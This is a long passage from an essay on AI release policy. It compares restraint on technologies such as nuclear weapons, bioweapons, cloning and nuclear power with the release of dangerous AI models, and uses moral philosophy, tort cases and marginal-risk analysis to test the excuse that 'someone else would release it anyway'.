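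Japan's experience with firearms fits this well. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country restricted guns for about 250 years, though historians disagree about how strictly. It could do this because it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed quickly.

Dafoe's account is more useful than the image of the stream because it identifies what would have to change. If competition drives the process, an agreement among the competitors can slow it, and so can one power strong enough to restrain the rest. Jan Kulveit, who researches how AI could gradually disempower people, makes a similar point in reply to Mechanize, arguing that its essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Kulveit thinks a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path, but concedes that humanity is not currently a very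 coordinated agent. This is a large concession if the dangerous releases are due in the next few years. However, the treaties of the last century needed much less than a fully coordinated civilisation.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and note that many countries built and kept stockpiling them. But states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, according to Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Nine countries have the bomb today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it by 1975.

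Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors monitor their nuclear material. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes, and promised to defend many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that American protection was a substitute for nuclear weapons, so these countries gave up less than it seems. But if governments can create a substitute where none existed, they can control more technologies than the argument implies.

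The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept most other countries from catching up for half a century after the leading powers had shown that a bomb could be built. It did not disarm those powers, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. In AI, developers behind the leaders have been catching up in months.

The treaty on biological weapons turned out much worse. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The United States destroyed its stocks, but it gave up rather little, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and biological weapons are hard to aim.

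The Soviet Union signed as well and then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer, ran much of it and employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992, by which time the violation had lasted about as long as the treaty had been in force.

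The Soviet programme was possible because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and because the equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. In game theory terms, this was a stag hunt in which neither side could see what the other was doing. An unverifiable promise to stop AI development would have the same weakness. But although the treaty failed to prevent development, the Soviet state kept its programme secret, and no government has offered such weapons to the public. A developer that publishes a model's weights does make the model available to the public.

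### Restraint in biology and medicine

Scientists have sometimes held back without any treaty. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that the experiments might create bacteria that spread antibiotic resistance or cancer genes. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health made such precautions a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as the fears began to look exaggerated.

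Asilomar is often cited as a precedent for restraint in AI, but it was a fairly easy case. The pause lasted only seven months and covered only some recombinant DNA experiments. The field was small and relied on public grants, and almost no biotechnology industry existed to object. An AI company that paused for seven months could lose most of its customers.

The norm against human reproductive cloning has lasted longer. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries then banned cloning people, and nobody has credibly shown that they have done so. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent counterexample but give it little weight, because a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage and only one generation has passed. They are probably right that impatient governments and companies have little use for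 clones. Still, a delay of one generation would be enormous in AI, where OpenAI's training pause in the summer lasted two weeks.

The norm against editing the genes of embryos that will become children has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He could break the norm with a small team, but he could not start an industry, because he needed hospitals, colleagues and willing parents for every further child, whereas someone who publishes a model's weights needs no further cooperation for the model to spread.

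Medicine also has a case where restraint worked but was probably a mistake. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that such trials might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several conventionally tested vaccines.

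The main obstacle to challenge trials is the ethics boards that review medical research in the United States, which date back to a 1974 law. As Korzekwa explains, people blame a board when a trial goes wrong but give it little credit when one goes well, so it has good reason to be cautious. The boards never banned challenge trials outright, and researchers ran at least 60 of them worldwide between 1970 and 2018. It is also unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing a month sooner, so they may not have had a strong incentive to use challenge trials.

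### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Korzekwa was summarising research by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at the research group AI Impacts. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This definition excludes projects that people dropped merely because they cost too much. The project has studied challenge trials, nuclear power and geoengineering in detail.

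Nuclear power is the case with the longest record. A table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries have forgone $1 billion to $10 billion in value and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Korzekwa gives a higher figure, tens of billions of dollars in some countries. The table dates American resistance from 1964, when opponents defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided to shut down its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident.

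Governments enforced this restraint in two ways. Italy banned nuclear power, while the United States kept it legal but regulated its safety so strictly that, according to Korzekwa, plants became ten times as expensive to build. Both rules are easy to enforce because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret.

Restraint also became easier to maintain because the restricted technology stayed expensive. New technologies usually get cheaper as producers gain experience, often by a constant fraction each time total output doubles. If that fraction is 20%, the product costs about 11% of its original price after ten doublings (0.8¹⁰), but if a government stops production after three, the price stays at about 51% (0.8³). Nuclear power followed a curve of this kind until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, builders learned less, and nuclear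 plants never got cheap enough to compete with coal, as they otherwise might have.

Limits on AI releases might work similarly, since developers learn from customers and use their money to train the next model. Korzekwa is very uncertain about this, because a company may be able to develop a dangerous system with little deployment. That uncertainty seems justified, since OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves AI, and a company can use such a system without selling it.

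Barnett and colleagues are right that nuclear power had substitutes. Italy can even buy electricity from France, which kept its reactors. Geoengineering is harder to explain away. Here it means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, which many governments could afford on their own. None has done it at scale, largely because climate scientists and activists have prevented the experiments that would have to come first.

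This may not last. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has yet deployed the technology, because the costs of warming are still fairly low. The taboo also depended on a few respected people. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

### Forgotten restraint and weak demand

Maas has also compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but wrote that many needed much further analysis. The list includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

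Most people have never heard of these projects, which is part of Maas's point. People remember the dangerous weapons that armies acquired, but historical records barely mention the abandoned ones, if at all, so we tend to underestimate how often people have held back. We may also decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though its designers thought at the time that it could.

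But a list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias, because many of them were not worth having. Maas includes American electric cars, which were as popular as petrol cars around 1900, and attributes their decline to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. The failure of supersonic passenger flight also has more than one explanation. The United States banned it over land in 1973 because of the noise, and Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to have a long career, retired in 2003. The ban removed many possible routes, but Concorde also burned so much fuel that few passengers could afford a ticket. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and if airlines still don't buy supersonic planes, we will know that demand was the problem.

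Even with 160 real cases, we would not know how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts at it that failed. Nuclear programmes are one of the few groups with an approximate total. Of 31 to 38 programmes, ten produced a bomb, which is between a quarter and a third. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can prevent a technology with overwhelming military advantages, at least for countries that come late to it.

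### How AI compares

The table compares AI with four of these technologies on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Edited embryos | Nuclear power | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Very high | Doubtful for states with nuclear weapons | Very low | Low | High |
| Visibility | Fairly high | Low | Low until someone talks | Very high | High for the largest data centres, low for a downloaded copy |
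| Capable actors | Dozens of states | Many states, perhaps some small groups | Many laboratories | Dozens of states | A few companies at the frontier, many more behind |
| Private profit | Low | Low | Modest so far | Moderate | Very high |
| Recall | Owners can dismantle warheads | Nobody can recall a contagious germ | Nobody can undo an edit in a living person | Owners can close plants | Possible for a paid service, impossible for published weights |

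No column in the table matches AI in every respect. The best prospects for control are at the frontier, where few companies have enough chips and their data centres are too large to hide. A treaty on training the largest models would resemble nuclear inspections more than the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated. Even so, Korzekwa warns that an inspector might struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Once someone has published the weights, biological weapons are the better comparison, because copies multiply and anyone can hide them.

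Profit is the biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were abandoned. Maas notes in the Verfassungsblog essay that countries and companies found it easier to abandon projects that needed years of work before earning any money. AI developers can sell almost every intermediate version. He adds that a single institution often controlled the abandoned technology, or the public disliked it, and that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. He concludes that we should be less pessimistic about restraint, but not highly optimistic.

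Whether restraint is enough also depends on how much failure the world can tolerate. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents half of them from being built prevents about half the waste. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, as Korzekwa thinks possible, a policy as successful as the one on nuclear power would still be inadequate. This is a reason not to rely on restraint alone to prevent loss of control. It matters less for cyberattacks, where even partial restraint prevents some of the harm.

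### Whether, when and in what form

Barnett and colleagues accept in one sentence of their essay that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology may be possible. They deny only that humanity can forgo a transformative technology altogether. Their concession covers nearly everything regulators decide about AI releases, such as when the public gets a capability and with what safeguards.

The order in which technologies arrive may matter more than the dates. Drago writes that "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", and that people can see a danger coming and develop the remedy first. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades before it could compete with coal. Drago overstates the result, since renewables produce about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half, and the world still burns a great deal of coal. But solar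 panels would hardly have become so cheap so soon if everyone had waited for the market. Drago admits that steering technology in this way is hard and expensive.

The example also applies less well when the danger is misuse. A good substitute reduces demand for coal because households don't care whether their electricity comes from coal or sunlight, but a criminal who wants a model without safeguards will not settle for a safer one. Against misuse, the better use of Drago's idea is to develop defences before the dangerous capability becomes public, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

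Drug regulation is a closer precedent for deciding whether to release an AI model than most cases of invention. A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and in 1960 an American firm applied to market it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. By the time the firm withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected some 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had only a small number of cases, though Kelsey could not prevent them all because the firm had given samples to American doctors.

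Thalidomide was already on sale in other countries, and an American company wanted to profit from it, but its release in the United States was not inevitable, and the regulator refused to approve it. A regulator could also block a model that a company offers as a paid service, at least within its own country. Open weights would be harder to block because, unlike a drug, they don't have to pass through customs and pharmacies.

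## Whether "someone else would do it anyway" is an excuse

Even if a rival will probably release an equally dangerous model soon if one developer holds back, that alone does not show that the developer is justified in releasing its own. Philosophers were debating this excuse, mostly in connection with weapons research, decades before AI companies used it.

### The chemist and the weapons job

*A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973) describes the case of George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the laboratory will carry on without him, and the man who would get the job instead would probably pursue the research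 with more zeal.

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the research would go more slowly than under his keener rival. The only reason against taking it seems to be George's discomfort. An AI developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same case for releasing a dangerous model.

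Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover observes that this excuse would cover almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse very hard to refute.

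Glover's best reply is that the scientist has counted too few consequences. If the scientist turns the job down, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. His refusal may slightly change what his colleagues think of such work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to lie every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover calls them spirals and gives the example of a run on a currency, in which each sale reduces confidence and leads to more sales.

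AI developers have more of these side effects to weigh than a junior chemist does. A company that withholds a model can assign the same engineers to defences, and its rivals may feel less rushed. Glover notes that it would have mattered a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell had refused to go along with the majority, whereas most people attract little attention. Jacob Coxon was closer to Russell in this respect when he resigned from Anthropic in September. The company could presumably fill his post, but his warning reached far more people than his research would have.

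Glover accepts the excuse when no side effects count against it. For example, a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects may be right to take the job. Glover adds that people who rely on the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it. This advice is awkward for AI companies, because saying publicly that others will release dangerous models anyway gives those others another reason to do so.

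### Integrity and complicity

Williams doubted that taking the job could be the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) separates two of his objections. The first is that utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. If George refuses and his rival speeds up the research, a utilitarian holds George responsible for the difference. The second is about integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and a utilitarian asks him to set it aside whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome.

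Glover calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man refuses to take part in the lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world without his help. Glover objects that when someone refuses in order to avoid taking part in a wrong, other people usually suffer for it. In another of Williams's stories, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveller can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Glover could admire a traveller who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would still think he had made the wrong decision.

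The appeal to integrity is much stronger for George than for a company, which has no conscience to betray and whose directors can quickly rewrite its mission statement. Because employees have consciences, integrity may be a good reason for a researcher to resign even if the company will hire a replacement, but it is a weaker reason for the company to withhold a model.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a different reason why an individual can be to blame without making a difference. He holds people accountable for a harm if they intentionally take part in causing it, "independently of the actual difference I make". Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses Kutz's example of the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many airmen took part that none of them individually changed the number of deaths, but we would think badly of an airman who therefore didn't care what had happened.

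This principle fits the staff of an AI company well, because they work on the same product and know that the company will release it. It fits rivals such as Moonshot and OpenAI badly, because they have no joint plan and each would be happy if the other disappeared. Katz sees a similar problem with blaming shoppers for what a manufacturer does, since buying something is hardly joining a group action. Katz argues instead that a purchase can contribute to a harm even if the harm would have happened anyway. Similarly, if a gang uses one developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, that model contributed to the attack even if the gang had another one ready.

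The legal philosopher John Gardner argues that accomplices make a difference through the people they help. If he is right, we can't judge whether releasing a model makes a developer complicit in attacks without asking how the release affects what attackers do.

### How much harm one release adds

Let *H* be the total harm that follows if the developer releases its model now. If it holds back, there is a probability *p* that another developer releases an equally dangerous model anyway, *T* months later. Each month of delay prevents harm *h*. The expected harm after holding back is then *p*(*H* − *hT*), and subtracting this from *H* gives the harm that the release adds:

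*H*(1 − *p*) + *h* · *T* · *p*

The first part covers the case where nobody else would have released such a model, so this developer causes all of the harm. The second covers the case where someone else would have, so the developer only makes the harm happen sooner.

With illustrative values of *H* = 100, *p* = 0.8, *h* = 3 and *T* = 4, the release adds 100 × 0.2 = 20 plus 3 × 4 × 0.8 = 9.6, or 29.6 in total. The developer is responsible for nearly a third of the expected harm, even though a rival would probably have released a similar model within four months. The table shows the results for other values of *p* and *T*.

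| Chance that someone else releases | No delay | 4 months | 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 56 | 60.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 29.6 | 36.8 |
| 95% | 5 | 16.4 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 12 | 21 |

The release adds nothing only if the rival is certain to act immediately. For Mythos Preview, a reasonable estimate of the rival's delay was five to seven months, so the right-hand side of the table is more realistic than the left.

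Developers can easily choose the wrong *p*. It should be the probability that someone else releases *after this developer has held back*. A company in a race sees how its rivals behave while it is racing them, and they might slow down if it did. The rival's model also has to be as dangerous in practice. If it is less capable or has much better safeguards, it would cause only part of the harm. And *h* should include only harm that the delay prevents permanently.

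A developer that is certain someone else will release, when the true probability is 80%, underestimates the added harm, putting it at 12 instead of 29.6. The error could be far worse with a pandemic. If a release would lead to 10 million deaths and the chance that nobody else would cause them is only one in a thousand, the first part of the formula still comes to 10,000 expected deaths. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be silly to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million.

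The release may still be justified. A model that adds 29.6 units of harm may also prevent 50 by helping defenders, or do a great deal of good in medicine. But the developer can't count the added harm as zero when weighing it against those benefits.

### Five developers with the same excuse

The formula has a more serious problem when everyone uses it. Suppose five developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week, and any one release would cause all 100 units of harm. Each developer thinks each of the other four has an independent 80% chance of releasing, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%. If the delay is about a quarter of a month, each developer calculates that its own release adds 0.16 units for the chance that nobody else releases and 0.75 for causing the harm sooner, or about 0.9 in total. All five release, and their estimates add up to about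 4.5 units, although the actual harm is 100.

Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but each took the behavior of the other four as fixed. The excuse works for each of them only because the others are also doing what needs to be excused.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" is of limited help, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. Glover reports this argument from the philosopher David Lyons. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons. But if every biologist took such a job only when an equally good biologist would otherwise take it, the results would hardly change. Once we include everything relevant in the description, we are back to asking what one person's act changes.

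Glover has a better answer for cases in which each person does a little harm. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any villager for that villager to notice. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every villager's loss. This seems right for AI releases that each make cyberattacks slightly cheaper. It doesn't help with the five developers, since any one of their models is enough to do all the damage.

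Parfit discusses a case closer to theirs, in which two people shoot him at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made any difference, given what the other did, so judging each act separately implies that neither did anything wrong. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that "together harm other people".

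Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This leaves out people like Fred Astaire. Parfit would also have survived if both killers and Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not a murderer. For the five developers, the smallest group is all five, because if any four had held back, the fifth would still have caused the harm. A company that had no such model is outside the group, as Astaire is.

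This test excuses some developers. In another of Parfit's cases, one man gives Parfit a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second man kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect, because this is the only way to save someone else's life. The second man would not have acted if the first had not, so the poisoner alone could have prevented the death, and Parfit blames only him. Now suppose one developer publishes a dangerous model, and another responds by selling a similar one that adds no harm and is useful to defenders. The second developer has a good excuse if it would otherwise have held back, but it belongs to the group if it would have released its model anyway. So it matters whether a company really waits for a careless rival to release first, as OpenAI's framework requires it to do before adjusting its safeguards.

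Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he writes that we never need to appeal to what people do together to explain why an individual acted wrongly. The two killers together did wrong, because together they could have let their victim live. But if each knew for certain that the other would shoot, neither act made things worse, and whether we should blame them depends on their motives. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely.

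Parfit's revised view does little to excuse the developers. He argues that each person ought to hold back if there is any chance that enough others will too and doing so can't make things worse. If holding back means giving something up, the person must weigh that loss against the chance. Real developers are never certain what their rivals will do, and their public statements affect each other's plans, much as the killers' agreement did. But the revised view does excuse a developer that has sincerely tried to get the others to stop, has good evidence that they won't, and would give up something valuable for nothing by holding back alone.

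### Whose conduct to take as given

In the same draft, Parfit points out that your actions are part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. A company can therefore treat its rivals' plans as facts about the world, provided it is honest about how uncertain those plans are, but an industry can't treat its members' plans that way.

A company's own future conduct is a harder case. Philosophers discuss it with a story about Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the story to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. A student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a worse job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the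 student will get no job. Procrastinate could write the comments, but she wouldn't write them if she agreed to.

Actualists think she should decline, because we should judge an option by what would actually happen if she chose it. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) is the classic defence of this view. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Critics of possibilism point out that the student gets the worst result if she follows this advice. Critics of actualism object that it excuses her too easily, since her own laziness frees her from the duty to help.

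Developers can use Procrastinate's excuse too. Suppose a company's best option is to withhold a model for good, its second best is to release it now with strong safeguards, and its worst is to wait six months and then rush it out with weak ones when investors lose patience. If the company would in fact give in to them, an actualist will tell it to release now. The company would then be using its own future weakness as an excuse, just as it might use a rival's plans.

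But actualism can also make the standard stricter. Suppose a company could safely release a model if it monitored it for misuse afterwards, but would neglect this once the next launch approached. A possibilist would say the company should release the model and monitor it, while an actualist would say it shouldn't release the model at all. I suspect regulators would often agree with the actualist, given how busy these companies are.

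Actualism also raises a puzzle about whether someone can do everything she ought to do. Procrastinate ought to say no, but she also ought to say yes and then write, and she can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she ought to say no only because she wouldn't write. If she did say yes and write, she would have no duty to say no. Her excuse would disappear if she behaved better, and so would the company's.

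Possibilists have a useful way to handle her weakness. They say she ought to agree and write the comments, but if she isn't going to write them, she ought to decline. Similarly, we can say that a company ought to withhold a model, and that if it is going to release the model anyway, it still ought to have withheld it but should at least use strong safeguards. *Probabilism* defends a position between the two camps, which seems to suit a formula that contains a probability.

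The dispute matters less if the company can bind itself. Many actualists take into account only those future acts that a person can't settle by deciding now. A company can sign contracts, give an outside body a veto or ask for a law that binds it, and then it is no longer merely predicting what it will do. Promises alone may not be enough, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to stop shows.

A government can partly change even what the rivals do. The next table applies the formula to three decisions. *H* and *h* are unchanged, and the values of *p* and *T* are again illustrative.

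| Who decides | Who might still release | *p* | *T* | Harm prevented by holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | All its rivals | 0.8 | 4 | 29.6 |
| One government, for every company in its country | Foreign developers | 0.5 | 7 | 60.5 |
| Several governments together | Developers that escape or break the agreement | 0.1 | 12 | 93.6 |

A government can't fairly say "they will do it anyway" about companies in its own country, because it can bind them by law. It can say this more fairly about foreign developers, but a group of governments that includes the main AI powers can hardly say it at all. The actual results may be much less favourable, especially if an agreement is easy to break, but a decision should prevent more harm as it covers more of those who might release a dangerous model.

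A government can prepare for companies to release harmful models and still think the companies ought not to release them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar example from Fred Feldman, in which a contrary child always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

### How courts treat the excuse

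Judges have faced the two killers' excuse in less dramatic cases. In tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another, they normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. They make an exception when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, a fire started by a locomotive merged with a second fire and burned the plaintiff's timber, which either fire would have burned alone. The court made the railway pay for all the damage, because otherwise two wrongdoers could both escape liability by blaming each other. It would have been more lenient if the second fire had had a natural cause, but a rival's AI release is not a natural event.

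Courts are more lenient with a defendant if another cause was about to harm the victim anyway and the victim could not have escaped it. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (New Hampshire, 1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and was electrocuted. The court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed very little for the years he had lost. This is the better precedent for a developer whose rival was certain to release an equally harmful model the next day. But the developer would need convincing evidence of what its rival would have done, which is harder to establish than the result of a fall from a bridge.

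Both courts were dividing up a loss that had already happened, whereas a decision about coal mining is closer to the question of whether to allow a release. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission for the Rocky Hill mine in Australia. The mining company had argued that if it didn't dig up the coal, new mines elsewhere would supply it, so refusing permission would not reduce emissions. Lawyers call this the market-substitution defence.

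Chief Judge Brian Preston found no evidence that new mines in India or Indonesia would replace the Rocky Hill coal mine. India had taxed coal and was expanding renewable energy. He thought other countries might also follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. Whether new mines could replace the coal would also depend on its price. In 2017, an American appeals court had similarly rejected a federal agency's assumption that other suppliers would fully replace the coal from a set of leases. When a supplier leaves the market, the price tends to rise and people buy less.

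These are all reasons to think that *p* in the formula is lower than the company said. A developer before the same judge would have to name the rival, show that its model was as capable and as easy to misuse, and say when it would be released. The security professionals who defended Fable 5 in June could do this for proofs of concept, but not for Mythos 5's fully autonomous attack chains.

Preston also thought the defence was illogical. If the environmental damage from a mine is unacceptable, he wrote, it does not become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative might do the same damage. This is convincing when the alternative is a vague forecast. It is less convincing when the alternative is certain, because refusing the mine may then achieve nothing, and Glover would ask who benefits from the judge avoiding responsibility for the damage.

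There is also some tension in the judgment. To show that the mine wasn't needed, Preston relied on evidence that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. But if those mines supply the coal instead, steelmakers will burn the same amount. His point about prices suggests they would burn somewhat less, though nobody worked out how much.

The case carries less weight than its fame suggests. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7* explains that the court was deciding the application on its merits, whereas many leading climate cases review whether someone else's decision was lawful. Preston would have refused the mine for its effects on the town and landscape alone, and treated the climate as a further reason. Even so, his reasoning spread. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, the state's planning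 commission rejected the large Bylong coal project that September on similar climate grounds.

### Marginal risk and open-weight models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, addresses a version of this question in AI policy. It proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst first describes the threat, then the existing risk and defences. She then asks what risk the open model adds, how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk, and how uncertain the answer is.

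This was a useful correction at the time. Some widely cited studies had shown that a chatbot would give out alarming information about viruses, but they hadn't checked whether a student could find the same information on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found it mostly insufficient to establish the marginal risk. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar approach, recommending that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

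The test is also more rigorous than the usual excuse because it compares a model with tools that already exist, so nobody has to guess what a rival will do next year. If a free model can already do the same thing equally well, *p* is 1 and *T* is 0, and releasing another model with that ability adds almost nothing.

The evidence from 2024 was soon out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A search engine was no longer the obvious comparison. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models that August, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with existing open-weight models. They found that it might be slightly better at biology but did not substantially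 advance on those models, which contributed to the decision to publish.

Critics of the test object that its baseline rises with each release. Suppose a regulator permits any model that adds no more than 5 units of harm to what is already possible, and each new model adds 4. After ten releases, every model has passed and analysts have measured each increase correctly, but the total has risen by 40 and nobody was responsible for it. A single model that added 40 units at once would have failed.

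Supporters of the test can reply that defences also improve. Software companies fix flaws and banks learn to recognise fake voices, so the harm from the first few models may have fallen by the time the tenth comes out. Kapoor and colleagues include defences in their analysis for this reason. The reply is fair for fraud and much of cybersecurity, but less reassuring for biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a new model.

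Regulators could instead compare every model with the state of the world on a fixed date. This would capture small increases in risk that add up over many releases, but after a few years regulators would be blocking models that added nothing to what anyone could already download. It would be better to use both comparisons. Regulators could use the marginal comparison to judge whether blocking a particular model would do any good, and the fixed one to track how far the total risk has risen and whether the rules for the most capable new models should therefore be stricter.

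A regulator should also be stricter with the developer whose model raises the baseline than with those that follow. In the example, the first release adds 4 units directly, but it also makes the second permissible, which makes the third permissible, and so on. A developer that publishes the most capable open model yet should therefore have to consider which later releases others could justify by pointing to it. By the same reasoning, the tenth developer to publish a capability has a much better excuse than the first.

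### "Better us than them"

Careful developers often claim that releasing their model makes things better, because it takes the place of a careless developer's release. This is a stronger claim than saying that the release makes no difference. It was also the best argument for George taking the job, since he would have kept a more zealous chemist out of the laboratory.

The claim can be true even if the careful model does some harm. Suppose a careful release causes 40 units of harm and a careless one causes 100. If both are available, attackers use the careless one, so the total is still 100. Suppose also that without the careful release, the chance of a careless one is 80%, which makes the expected harm 80. If the careful release has no effect on the careless developer, the expected harm rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88. It falls below 80 only if the careful release reduces the chance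 of a careless one from 80% to less than about 67%, which means preventing more than one in six of the careless releases that would otherwise have happened. With better safeguards on the careful model, that fraction would be smaller. These numbers are illustrative too, but preventing one in six careless releases doesn't sound impossible.

However, George has an advantage that AI developers lack, because if he takes the job, his rival can't have it. Releasing a model doesn't stop others from releasing theirs. Customers who want a reliable assistant may choose the careful company, but a criminal will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and the careful company's success doesn't remove that model. Within three months of Fable 5's launch, Moonshot and Z.ai had both published the weights of rival models. We don't know what they would have done if Fable had never appeared, but its launch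 didn't prevent either release.

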